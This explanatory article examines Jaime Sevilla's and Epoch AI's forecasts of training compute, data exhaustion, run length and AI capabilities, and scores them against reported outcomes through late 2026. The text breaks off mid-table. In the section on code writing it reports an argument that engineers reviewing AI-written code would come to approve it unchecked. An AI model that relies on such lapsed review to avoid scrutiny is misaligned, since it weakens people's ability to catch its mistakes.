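# Jaime Sevilla's predictions about AI and how they have turned out

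## How Sevilla makes forecasts and how they can be checked

Jaime Sevilla is a Spanish researcher who forecasts the development of artificial intelligence, and the co-founder and chief executive of Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI and extends them into the future. His public predictions cover how much computation companies will use to train their models, what the models will be able to do and by when, and how much AI will add to company revenues and economic growth. Many of them concern 2030 or later, but the outcomes of a few are already known.

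Sevilla earned degrees in mathematics and computer engineering in Madrid and began a doctorate in AI at the University of Aberdeen in 2020. According to *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI* (Henshall, 2024), he noticed during the pandemic that nobody was systematically tracking how machine learning was changing. In his spare time, he and Pablo Villalobos went through hundreds of papers and recorded how much computing power and data each important model had used. He paused the doctorate, recruited volunteers and published the results in early 2022, and Epoch AI started that April. He had earlier worked on methods for combining several people's forecasts into one (CSER, *Jaime Sevilla*) and written a series of posts on forecasting quantum computing (Sevilla's forum profile, *Jaime Sevilla*).

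### From a chip count to a straight line

The forecasts start from that database. Each entry needs a figure for training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps (floating point operations, or FLOP) used to train the model. If a developer publishes its hardware and training time, the figure can be calculated by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each chip can do per second, the share of that capacity in actual use, and the number of seconds. For example, ten thousand chips that each perform 4x10^14 useful operations a second would perform about 3.5x10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The inputs are invented round numbers, but the total is about right for a leading model of 2023.

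Leading developers have become reluctant to publish such details, so much of the work consists of inferring them from indirect evidence. Sevilla described an example in an October 2024 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*. Google had not given full details of how it trained its Gemini Ultra model. Epoch AI first estimated the training compute by guessing how many of Google's own AI chips the company had used and for how long, and multiplying. It then made a second estimate from Gemini Ultra's published benchmark scores, extrapolating from the scores and compute estimates it already had for older models on the same tests. The two estimates were fairly close. Sevilla settled on around 5x10^25 FLOP and said this could be off by a factor of five, which gives a range of 10^25 to 2.5x10^26.

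The agreement is reassuring, though perhaps less than it seems, because the benchmark method works only if the new model turns compute into scores about as efficiently as the older ones did. Sevilla said in the same interview that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance was falling about threefold every year. Without a correction for that, the method would overestimate the compute used for a model one year newer than its comparison group by a factor of about three.

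The next step is to fit a growth rate. On a logarithmic scale, steady multiplication is a straight line whose slope gives the yearly rate, about 4x in the figure Sevilla gave Filan. A mistake about one model hardly moves a line fitted through many, and if every estimate were too high by the same factor, the slope would not change. Errors that grow over time are more serious, and there is some reason to worry about them because developers disclose the least about their newest models. For example, if a line is drawn through only the first and last models in a five-year series, and the last estimate is five times too high, true growth of 4x a year will look like 5.5x.

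Dating the models is a smaller problem. Epoch AI uses the public release date, since outsiders often don't know when training began. Filan objected that a company could then shift the trend by announcing a model a month earlier or later, and Sevilla agreed (at 4x a year, compute grows about 12% a month). Sevilla also said he expects companies' internal models to be perhaps two or even four times larger than the public ones, which is a lead of six months to a year on the same trend. A prediction about the largest training run completed by some date is therefore easier to fulfil than one about the largest publicly released model.

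Then comes the extrapolation itself, which is only compounding. Growth of 4x a year gives 4 x 4 x 4 x 4 x 4 = 1,024 times as much after five years. Small changes in the rate make large changes in the result:

| Growth per year | Increase after five years | Years to a 10,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 98x | 10.1 |
| 3x | 243x | 8.4 |
| 4x | 1,024x | 6.6 |
| 5x | 3,125x | 5.7 |

Raising the growth rate from 4x to 5x a year triples the five-year result, and lowering it to 3x cuts the result by three quarters. A factor-of-five error in the starting point matters less, because at 4x a year it moves every later date by only 14 months. The rate is therefore the more important thing to check, but it is hard to check early. After two years, growth of 3x a year has produced a ninefold increase and growth of 4x a sixteenfold one, and that gap is well within the uncertainty Sevilla admits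 for a single model. Telling the two rates apart takes many models or several more years.

Sevilla told Filan that the question of why the line stays straight keeps him awake at night. Better chips explain only a small part of the growth, because the performance of AI chips had improved by about 35% a year. Longer training runs and less precise number formats add something, but most of the rest comes from companies spending more on each run. Sevilla guesses that they scale up gradually because a huge run can go wrong and waste everything, and because waiting a year gives them better methods and somewhat better chips. In the first episode of Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours*, from January 2025, his colleague Ege Erdil said he had no good explanation for why so many technological trends turn out so regular. The method therefore relies on a regularity that its users can't fully explain,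 and it also relies on investors, who could change their minds.

The last step is therefore to look for limits that would slow the trend. Electricity is the clearest case. In the January 2025 episode, Sevilla estimated that training a GPT-4-class model takes 15 to 30 megawatts of power (OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023). He estimated that a run with 10,000 times the compute would need only 200 to 250 times the power, because chips will waste less energy and the run can last longer. He put the total at 5 to 15 gigawatts, more than a typical nuclear plant produces. (Multiplying his figures gives about 3 to 7.5 gigawatts, so the upper end must include some extra allowance.) He then compared the total with data centers' past growth and power companies' plans, and judged it achievable. A similar check on chips depended on whether TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, would keep expanding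 at its usual pace.

Training time also has a limit, because past a certain length a company does better to wait and start a shorter run later with improved chips and methods. Once runs stop getting longer, that part of the growth disappears.

Forecasting what AI will be able to do takes one more, less precise step. Sevilla compares the expected increase in compute with a past increase of similar size. For example, GPT-4 used about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-2, its predecessor from 2019, so another 10,000-fold increase should bring a comparable improvement. This method has no measured trend in capabilities to extend, so two people can agree on the compute and still expect AI systems with very different abilities.

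### Possible, most likely, or as likely as not

In the January 2025 episode, Sevilla said the group expected the 10,000-fold increase over GPT-4 by the end of the decade. Tamay Besiroglu, another colleague, asked how sure he was, and whether it was 50% or above or below that. Sevilla gave no number, but said he was pretty confident that companies could do it "if there is the willingness to do it". He had moved from an expectation to a feasibility estimate, which covers what could be built by a date but does not predict that it will be.

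The expectation and the feasibility estimate need different tests. If the largest training run of 2030 used only 1,000 times GPT-4's compute because companies preferred to use their chips for serving customers, the expectation would have failed but the feasibility estimate would not. The feasibility estimate would be refuted only if a company had the money and the will to do the larger run but could not get the power or the chips. Because feasibility estimates are hard to refute, they deserve less credit when they turn out to be right.

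A modal scenario is the single course of events that a forecaster thinks most likely, even if its probability is low. Sevilla and Yafah Edelman, Epoch AI's head of data and trends, put one together in a September 2025 podcast that followed AI up to 2040. They went forward step by step, each time choosing what seemed most likely to happen next. A long chain of likely steps is unlikely to come true in full. Five independent steps with a 70% chance each will all come true only 17% of the time. Toward the end, one of the speakers, apparently Sevilla, called the exact story "very, very unlikely". It therefore makes more sense to check which steps came true, and whether the others came early or late, than to check whether the whole story came true.

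Near the end of the same conversation, Sevilla added that his median was later than the modal scenario, "potentially a decade later". A median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Sevilla could see more ways for AI to slow down than to speed up, and that asymmetry pushes the median later than the most likely date. For example, a forecaster might give an event an 8% chance of happening in 2026–2030, 24% in 2031–2035, 15% in 2036–2040 and 12% in 2041–2045, with the remaining 41% spread over all later years and never. The most likely five-year window is then 2031–2035, but the median falls in 2041–2045, and the forecaster thinks it 68% likely that the event will not have happened by the end of 2035.

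Sevilla's modal (most likely) date for full cognitive automation, meaning AI that can do every task needing only thought as cheaply as a person, was 2034. If the extra decade applies to that milestone, his median is around 2044. Calling the forecast wrong in 2036 because people still do some of that work would treat the mode as a median. Arrival in 2028 would be six years before the mode but about 16 years before the median.

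A single outcome isn't enough to judge a median forecast either, since a good forecaster's medians should be too early half the time and too late half the time. But if eighteen out of twenty medians were too late, that would be a poor record, even if no single miss was large.

One of the two speakers, apparently Edelman from the context, suggested using the modal scenario as a baseline and revisiting it after two years, in September 2027. This is a good suggestion because AI will look far more impressive by then even in the slow scenarios, so a forecaster can learn very little from being impressed. The useful measure is whether progress is ahead of or behind the baseline.

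### Whose forecast, and has it come true?

A prediction is Sevilla's own if he alone wrote or said it, but a co-authored one belongs to all its authors and may be a compromise or the output of a model. His Epoch AI staff page, *Jaime Sevilla*, lists nine authors for GATE, a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, so its growth figures can't be taken as any one author's personal belief. Another Epoch AI model gave a 50% chance that AI able to change society as much as the industrial revolution did would exist by 2033, but Sevilla told Henshall that staff members' personal predictions of when this would happen ranged from a decade away to a century away.

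Sevilla's colleagues can disagree widely, so their forecasts can't be assumed to be his. In the *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil's median for when US economic growth will pass 5% a year is 2055 to 2060, while Matthew Barnett, then also at Epoch AI, has a median of 2035 to 2040.

The date of a forecast also matters, because the forecast should be judged against what people knew at the time. A later revision is a new forecast and does not replace the old one. The wording of the target matters as well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a good example of careful scoring, from a survey in which 421 people answered questions with fixed dates and measures. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was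 $30.4 billion. However, the survey had given people a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The combined total by December was around $6.4 billion, so a prediction that revenue would triple would mean different things depending on which starting figure was used.

A prediction has resolved when its outcome is known. A prediction about 2030 has not resolved in 2026, so we can only say whether events are on pace for it.

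Sevilla has no known bets, scored tournament entries or signed, dated list of predictions. Two of his colleagues, Barnett and Besiroglu, bet money in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* against people who expected AI to match humans across the board within a few years. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, but their loss is not part of Sevilla's record.

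Quotes from the September 2025 podcast are hard to attribute because its published transcript mostly leaves out the speakers' names, and a new paragraph does not always mean a new speaker. Readers have to identify the speaker from context, such as when one addresses the other as "Yafah", or by listening to the recording. The transcript opens with an unattributed preview in which someone would "not be that surprised" if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, within five years. In the full conversation, the remark appears to be Edelman's, though it is easy to mistake for Sevilla's because he introduces himself a few lines after the preview. Just before it in that conversation, Sevilla seems to have made the more general prediction that by the end of the decade, AI would have done most of the work on one famous problem in mathematics or physics, with people pointing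 it in the right direction. He mentioned the Riemann hypothesis as an example, then added, "Maybe not that specific one".

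## Predictions about training compute and the largest models

Sevilla predicts that the training compute of the largest AI models will keep growing about four- or fivefold a year. This is his oldest prediction and the easiest to check. He and various co-authors have restated it several times since 2022, and most of his other forecasts depend on it.

### Four to five times a year

Sevilla first published an estimate of the growth in training compute in *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), written with Villalobos and others. The paper estimated the training compute of more than 120 models going back to the 1950s and found that compute had grown about 4x a year since 2010, with slower growth among the very largest recent models.

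Sevilla and Edu Roldán repeated the analysis in May 2024 with three times as many estimates. In Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, they put the growth rate for notable models at 4.1x a year, with a 90% confidence range of 3.7x to 4.6x. For frontier models, which they now defined as models among the ten largest when released, they found growth of 4.2x a year since 2018. They recommended "4-5x" a year as a summary and thought that rate was likely to continue in the near future unless new bottlenecks or breakthroughs appeared.

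The frontier figure is less reliable than the overall one. Sevilla and Roldán left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used unusually large amounts of compute for their time. Including them lowers growth since 2018 to 3.3x a year. At that rate, compute after five years would be less than a third of what the frontier figure implies.

They also checked whether the trend could have predicted the largest models of 2023. Growth of 4x a year from GPT-3 in 2020 gives 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, and 5x a year gives 3x10^25. Their estimate for GPT-4 was 2x10^25. This is a weak test because the data used to calculate the growth rates already included GPT-4. Using only data from before GPT-3, they got rates of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models, which would have put GPT-4 between 8x10^24 and 7x10^25 FLOP.

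Grok 4 is a better test because it came out after the article. Elon Musk's company xAI released it in July 2025, and its training run is the largest that Epoch AI lists, at about 5x10^26 FLOP. Extrapolating from Google's Gemini Ultra, released 19 months earlier, gives 4.5x10^26 FLOP with growth of 4x a year and 6.4x10^26 with 5x. So the forecast did well, although growth of 3x a year would have given 2.8x10^26, and estimates for single models are too uncertain to rule that out.

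### Edelman's case for a slowdown

In the September 2025 podcast, Sevilla gave the current growth rate as 5x a year. Edelman replied that it was probably already lower and would fall further within two years. Part of the growth had come from longer training runs, and she thought companies would not want runs much longer than three to six months, because a model still needs a lot of work after its main training before customers can use it. If runs stopped getting longer, she expected growth of 2.5x to 3x a year.

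Sevilla called this a bold claim. He pointed to Stargate, OpenAI's huge data center project, and said companies were building giant clusters of chips precisely to train giant models. He believed xAI had used nearly all of its Memphis cluster to train Grok. Edelman answered that Grok 3 had used about 80,000 chips when the cluster had between 100,000 and 200,000, and that Grok 4 was Grok 3 with a smaller amount of extra training. Sevilla said these numbers moved him "a bit in your direction", and that growth might already be slowing.

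He still doubted that longer training runs mattered so much. He remembered their length growing by about 30% a year, and taking that out of 5x leaves 3.8x, well above Edelman's range. The measurements are inconclusive. Epoch AI found that training time has grown 1.4x a year since 2020, which would leave 3.6x. But it also attributes about a third of all growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and removing that third (on a logarithmic scale) leaves 2.9x, which is what Edelman said.

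The supply of chips is better evidence for a slowdown. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the computing power that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. If that continues, the world's total stock of AI computing power will eventually grow at about the same rate. For the largest training run to keep growing 5x a year, its share of the world's chip time would then have to double every year, making it 32 times as large after five years.

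Recent growth in computing power suggests that the largest training runs could grow somewhat faster than Edelman expected for the next few years without getting any longer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the growth of OpenAI's own computing power at around 4x a year in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI also found that the record for the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a rate of 3.3x a year.

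Companies also have other uses for their chips. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, said that one very large run could have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which he thought would be "pretty irresponsible". OpenAI also needs chips for experiments and for serving its users.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still puts growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5x a year since 2020. That figure is an average over about six years, so it doesn't refute Edelman. Five years at 5x followed by one at 2.5x would average almost 4.5x. Only estimates for several of the largest models of 2026 could show whether growth has slowed, and the developers have not published the figures.

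### What could be built by 2030

In August 2024 Sevilla and several colleagues asked whether growth of 4x a year could physically continue to the end of the decade. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* looks at four limits and estimates the largest training run that each would allow:

| Limit | Estimated supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3x10^29 |
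| Power across many sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2x10^28 to 2x10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5x10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6x10^28 to 2x10^32 |
| Delay | Not a matter of supply | 3x10^30 to 10^32 |

The H100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time. Tokens are the word fragments, or pieces of images and sound, that a model learns from. The delay limit exists because training happens in steps, and each step takes a minimum time for data to pass through the model and between chips. Larger models need more steps in sequence. Developers can process more data in each step, but beyond a certain point the benefit shrinks.

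Sevilla and his colleagues concluded that a training run of 2x10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would likely be feasible by 2030. They expected power to be the first limit reached, followed by chips. Their low estimates for power, chips and data each allow less than 2x10^29 FLOP, so a poor outcome on any one of them would prevent the run.

They estimated the power from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with about 4x10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 megawatts in all. A run of 2x10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. But they expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, a switch to less precise arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts.

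They then estimated how much power one company could get. US data center capacity might grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030, with 60 going to uses other than AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and put 80% of its share into one run, that run would have about 8 gigawatts. This leaves little to spare, and each assumption could easily be wrong by a third.

Data center construction is roughly on pace so far. The largest known AI data center in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Running at 40% of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a site of that size could perform about 5x10^27 FLOP in 100 days, ten times the compute used to train Grok 4. A training run of 2x10^29 FLOP would need about 11 million H100-equivalents for nearly nine months, even with faster 8-bit arithmetic. If the size of the largest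 site kept doubling every seven months, one that big would exist by mid-2028. Meta's planned Hyperion site is behind that pace. It is expected to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, compared with about 6 million on the trend.

### The forecast of 10^29

The 2024 figure is a feasibility estimate. In the podcast a year later, Sevilla and Edelman discussed how large the largest run would actually be at the end of the decade. One of them suggested 10^29 FLOP, half the size of the run that Sevilla and his colleagues had judged feasible. The reply, "I think so", seems to be Edelman's, judging by the flow of the conversation, but Sevilla accepted the figure and they based the rest of their scenario on it.

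One of them then described 10^29 as a thousand times more compute than current training runs, which implies a starting point of 10^26. Grok 3 had passed that level in February 2025, the first model to do so according to Epoch AI, and Grok 4 was about five times above it. The choice of starting point makes a large difference to the growth required:

| Starting point in 2025 | Increase needed by 2030 | Growth per year |
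|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP ("a thousand times") | 1,000x | 4.0x |
| 5x10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 200x | 2.9x |

If growth is measured from 10^26, the forecast contradicts the slowdown that Edelman had just argued for, because growth of 2.5x to 3x a year would reach only 1x10^28 to 2.4x10^28. The two are nearly compatible if growth is measured from Grok 4, since the same rates would then reach 5x10^28 to 1.2x10^29. Grok 4 is the better starting point because the forecast is about the largest run, so 2.9x a year is the better figure. That is slower than the recent growth of the largest data centers but faster than the growth of new chip capacity worldwide.

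An estimate from outside Epoch AI supports the same conclusion. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts Anthropic's Mythos 5, one of the largest models of 2026, at perhaps 1.3x10^27 FLOP and projects 2x10^28 by 2028. Reaching 10^29 in 2030 would then require growth of only 2.2x a year.

### When the text runs out

Sevilla has also co-written forecasts of when developers will run out of human-written text. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues expected the supply of high-quality text, such as books, news and scientific papers, to run out before 2026. In 2024 they revised their forecast to cover all public text, which they expected to run out between 2026 and 2032. By then researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could work as well as high-quality sources, and that a model could keep learning from the same text over several passes.

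The first forecast was therefore too early, and its authors withdrew it before the date arrived. The period covered by the second has only just begun. Developers have also relied more on other kinds of training, which reduces the need for text without adding to the supply. But the shortage may still come. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that a training run of 2x10^28 FLOP in 2028 would have less than a quarter of the data it needs.

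### The longest run worth doing

Sevilla also made a forecast in 2022 about how long a training run can be before a company would do better to wait and start a shorter one later. He told Filan that a ten-year run would be "completely outclassed" by runs that began in its last year. He compared this to the sequencing of human DNA, where, as he recalled, a project that started years later finished first.

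The limit follows from assuming that a run must finish on a fixed date and keeps the chips and methods it started with. If the run lasts L years, its useful compute is proportional to L x e^(-rL), where r is the natural logarithm of the combined yearly improvement factor for chips and methods. A longer run has more time but must start with worse technology, and useful compute is largest when L = 1/r.

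In *The Longest Training Run* (2022), Sevilla and colleagues put the limit at 14 to 15 months, which corresponds to combined progress of about 2.3x a year. Epoch AI later updated the inputs to 3x a year for methods and 1.35x a year for the price-performance of chips. Together these give 4.05x a year, so r is 1.4 and the limit is 8.6 months. The uncertainty range is 6.1 to 14.2 months, so most of the original estimate now lies just above it.

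The typical frontier training run is still shorter than the limit of around nine months. Epoch AI's central estimate is that it will reach the limit in May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. That will be the first real test of the forecast, because developers will have to choose between stopping at the limit and training for longer. The limit also conflicts slightly with the feasibility estimate, which assumed that a run of 2x10^29 FLOP on a 5-gigawatt campus would take more than 300 days.

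### GPT-5, GPT-4.5 and GPT-6

In September 2025 Edelman, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Sevilla and Anson Ho made a more specific forecast in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Before GPT-5, each whole-numbered GPT model had used around 100 times the compute of the one before, but they argued that GPT-5 had probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only months earlier.

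They attributed this to a change in how developers train models. Most of the compute had always gone into pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, and only about a hundredth as much into post-training, which refines its behavior. From late 2024, new post-training methods for step-by-step reasoning worked so well that a developer could cut pre-training about tenfold and still get an equally good model. In their illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now do what had previously taken $200 million and $2 million. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, and applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too long.

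They did not expect this to last. They cited an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pre-training compute, it would catch up in eight months, and any further increase would require a larger total training budget. So they thought GPT-6 would need much more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. They warned that shortages of good training data or practice tasks could hinder this growth.

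OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. It has not disclosed the training compute of any of the three models, so the claim about GPT-5 remains an estimate. The evidence for GPT-6 is good. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI described Astra as the product of its largest-ever training run, with more than 100,000 GPUs (AI chips). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that no earlier OpenAI run had used that many. "Largest" could refer to the number of chips rather than total compute, but the chips were also newer. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive identified them as Grace Blackwell chips.

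A rough calculation supports the forecast. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, 100,000 of them would perform about 9x10^26 FLOP in 100 days, or 1.7x10^27 with lower-precision arithmetic. Sevilla and his co-authors thought that GPT-4.5 had cost slightly less to train than Grok 4, so it probably used no more than about 5x10^26 FLOP. At the lower speed, Astra's run would have used less than that only if it lasted under two months. The forecast therefore almost certainly came true, but it was fairly safe because OpenAI was about to add so many chips.

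To reach 10^29 in 2030, the compute used in the largest training run would have to grow 2.9x a year from Grok 4. At that rate, the largest run would have been about 1.7x10^27 when Astra came out. Astra would match that only with the faster arithmetic or a longer run.

The same article also made the broader prediction that training compute would return to its old growth trend, though "perhaps not for long". This is more doubtful. Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) and a reply to that post. That limit is about five times GPT-4's compute, more than three years later, whereas growth of 4x a year would have given roughly 90 times. Anthropic's largest models may have used far more, since the statement covers only most of its models. Still, many leading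 models of 2026 were evidently smaller runs than Grok 3. The trend that Sevilla has tracked since 2022 describes the largest runs, and it has become a poor guide to how much compute a typical leading model uses.

### Bigger sites before distant ones

If one site cannot supply enough power, a developer can split a training run among several. In an October 2025 report for Epoch AI, Sevilla and Anton Troynikov described a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. They presented this as workable, but predicted that developers would first build single sites of several gigawatts. The highest power estimates in the 2024 report had depended on combining distant sites.

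Developers have followed the predicted order so far. OpenAI trained Astra at one Stargate site in Texas. The record for power at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Google probably used more than one data center to train Gemini Ultra in 2023, but splitting a run among a few buildings is much easier than coordinating a dozen sites across a continent.

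The largest sites still draw only about a gigawatt, so the multi-gigawatt stage has not arrived. Gigawatt-scale sites take about two years to build, which gives some warning before they open. If the power draw of the largest site keeps doubling every ten months, one site could supply the 6 gigawatts needed for a training run of 2x10^29 FLOP by early 2029. In that case, developers would have little reason to link distant sites sooner, unless local grids or power plants could not keep up.

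## Predictions about what AI will be able to do, and when

### A famous problem in mathematics

Sevilla's clearest success so far is a prediction from his September 2025 podcast with Edelman. He said that by the end of the decade AI would have done most of the work on one famous problem, with people guiding it. This has since happened with the problem he used as an example.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI. They divided the work much as Sevilla had described. Alpöge guided the approach until, as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

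The proof was written as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after several independent checks, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein used his own computer checks to confirm both this proof and a 76,000-line version that appeared on November 25.

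The proof is correct, however it was produced. The claim that AI did most of the work rests mainly on the account of Alpöge, who works for the company that sells Claude. The proof's length is some independent evidence, since a person writing 100 lines a day would need more than 460 years to write 17 million lines. But the later version is less than 1/200 as long, and writing out steps is easier than finding them.

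The proof came 14 months after the podcast and about four years before Sevilla's deadline, the end of 2030, so his prediction was right. If he had thought every month up to the deadline equally likely, he would have given a solution this early about a 23% chance. He probably thought later months were more likely, because he was describing what a model trained with 10^29 FLOP could do. The largest models of 2026 probably used only one or two percent of that, so he overestimated how much training compute a solution would take.

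He had a good reason to expect rapid progress in mathematics. In October 2024 he told Filan that developers could make their own training data in fields with right answers, such as mathematics and programming, by having a model attempt many problems and training the next model on the correct solutions. He mentioned AlphaGeometry, a system that had learned from artificial examples to solve olympiad geometry problems. In the podcast he again singled out fields with objective answers, but his more ordinary example for 2030 was an AI that spends a couple of days on a problem that would take a mathematician weeks, a more modest feat than proving the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

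### Who writes the code

Programming also has answers that a computer can check, but Sevilla was at first more cautious about it than Edelman. She said she would not be surprised if people had stopped writing code by the end of the decade, while he said he would be very surprised. He added that there was a big gap between automating the writing of code and automating everything an engineer does in a day. Edelman agreed that engineers would still have jobs, since much of their time already went into testing, talking to other teams and deciding what to build.

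Sevilla moved toward her view as they talked. He accepted that AI could write most code, and later said it seemed correct that AI would automate all the code writing that people do. He still expected software engineers to review most of the code. He argued that companies care about security and would not want programs that only an AI could understand.

Edelman doubted that the review would mean much. Reviewers would occasionally think they had found a mistake, look into it and discover that the AI was right. After enough of this they would approve everything. Companies that skipped the review could also charge less, and their customers would not be able to tell the difference.

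Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) has since reported, citing an Anthropic securities filing, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. According to the filing, engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line, which is what Sevilla expected.

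Anthropic's figure shows that AI can write nearly all the code at a large software company four years before Sevilla's date, but one company's figure doesn't show what is typical. Anthropic makes the tool, its engineers know it unusually well, and it had a reason to impress investors shortly before selling shares (though also a legal duty not to mislead them). A bank with decades of old software is in a different position. The percentage also doesn't prove that people have stopped writing code. If output per engineer is 45 times the 2024 level and engineers write even a tenth of it themselves, each writes 4.5 times as much code as an engineer contributed in 2024.

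The increase in output is better evidence on the disagreement about code review. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading code in 2024 would need 45 hours a day to read 45 times as much at the same pace. Engineers may still review the code, as Sevilla predicted, but they now either check most of it much less closely or have AI do much of the checking.

### Benchmark scores

Sevilla has no known numerical forecast of his own for a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems on which forecasts are easy to score. The closest is a remark in Epoch AI's January 2025 podcast about FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch had recently created. According to the remark, the median expectation among Epoch's staff was that AI would be able to solve many of the research-level questions by the end of the decade. The transcript attributes the remark to Erdil, but it comes immediately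 after one of his answers and reads like Sevilla's next question.

That expectation also came true early. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on the revised Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. It solved the last problem in the tier that no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to separate the best models. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025.

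Forecasts for the end of 2025 illustrate how hard it is to get the timing right. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people, recruited mainly through X and its newsletter. It asked them to predict scores on five benchmarks related to AI research, as well as OpenAI's official risk ratings, company revenue and public concern about AI. Although 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, four fifths of those had five years or less, and Epoch AI's analysis describes the respondents as fairly junior. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The respondents therefore expected fast progress, and their accuracy can't be taken as typical of forecasters in general.

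| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at the start | Median forecast | Score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real problems in Python software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
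| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code supplied at the start and 1 matches human experts. The final score covers only five of the seven tasks, and some of the strongest models were never tested, so the near-perfect forecast may have been a little low.

The respondents' largest error was underestimating scores on Cybench. Some ignored the existing trend because the tasks looked difficult, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, where they expected scores to approach the ceiling quickly.

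A colleague of Sevilla's made less accurate predictions for the two best-known benchmarks. In early 2025, Epoch AI's *AI progress is about to speed up* gave median forecasts of 75% on FrontierMath and 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year. Its argument, much like Sevilla's, was based on compute. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every five months, using ten times as much compute is equivalent to about 17 months of improvement in methods. Adding the ten months left in 2025 gave more than two years' worth of progress by the end of the year.

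The FrontierMath forecast was 34 points too high. A likely reason is that compute grew less than expected, since GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. But AI had probably reached the predicted level by September 2026, only months later than forecast. A model that scores 97.6% on the hardest problems would presumably score over 75% on the rest.

The miss on SWE-bench Verified is harder to interpret. Epoch AI's analysis of the survey estimated that 5 to 10% of the problems were faulty and found that 87% had been solved by at least one model, so it seemed possible to beat the best single score of 80.9%. But according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Seeing the problems in training raises scores and the faulty tests lower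 them, so a gap of seven or nine points is weak evidence of how well anyone forecast programming ability.

### Dates for full automation

Sevilla has spoken several times about when AI might match people across the board, often under the name AGI (artificial general intelligence). The milestone was different almost every time:

| When | Milestone | Sevilla's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did | No date |
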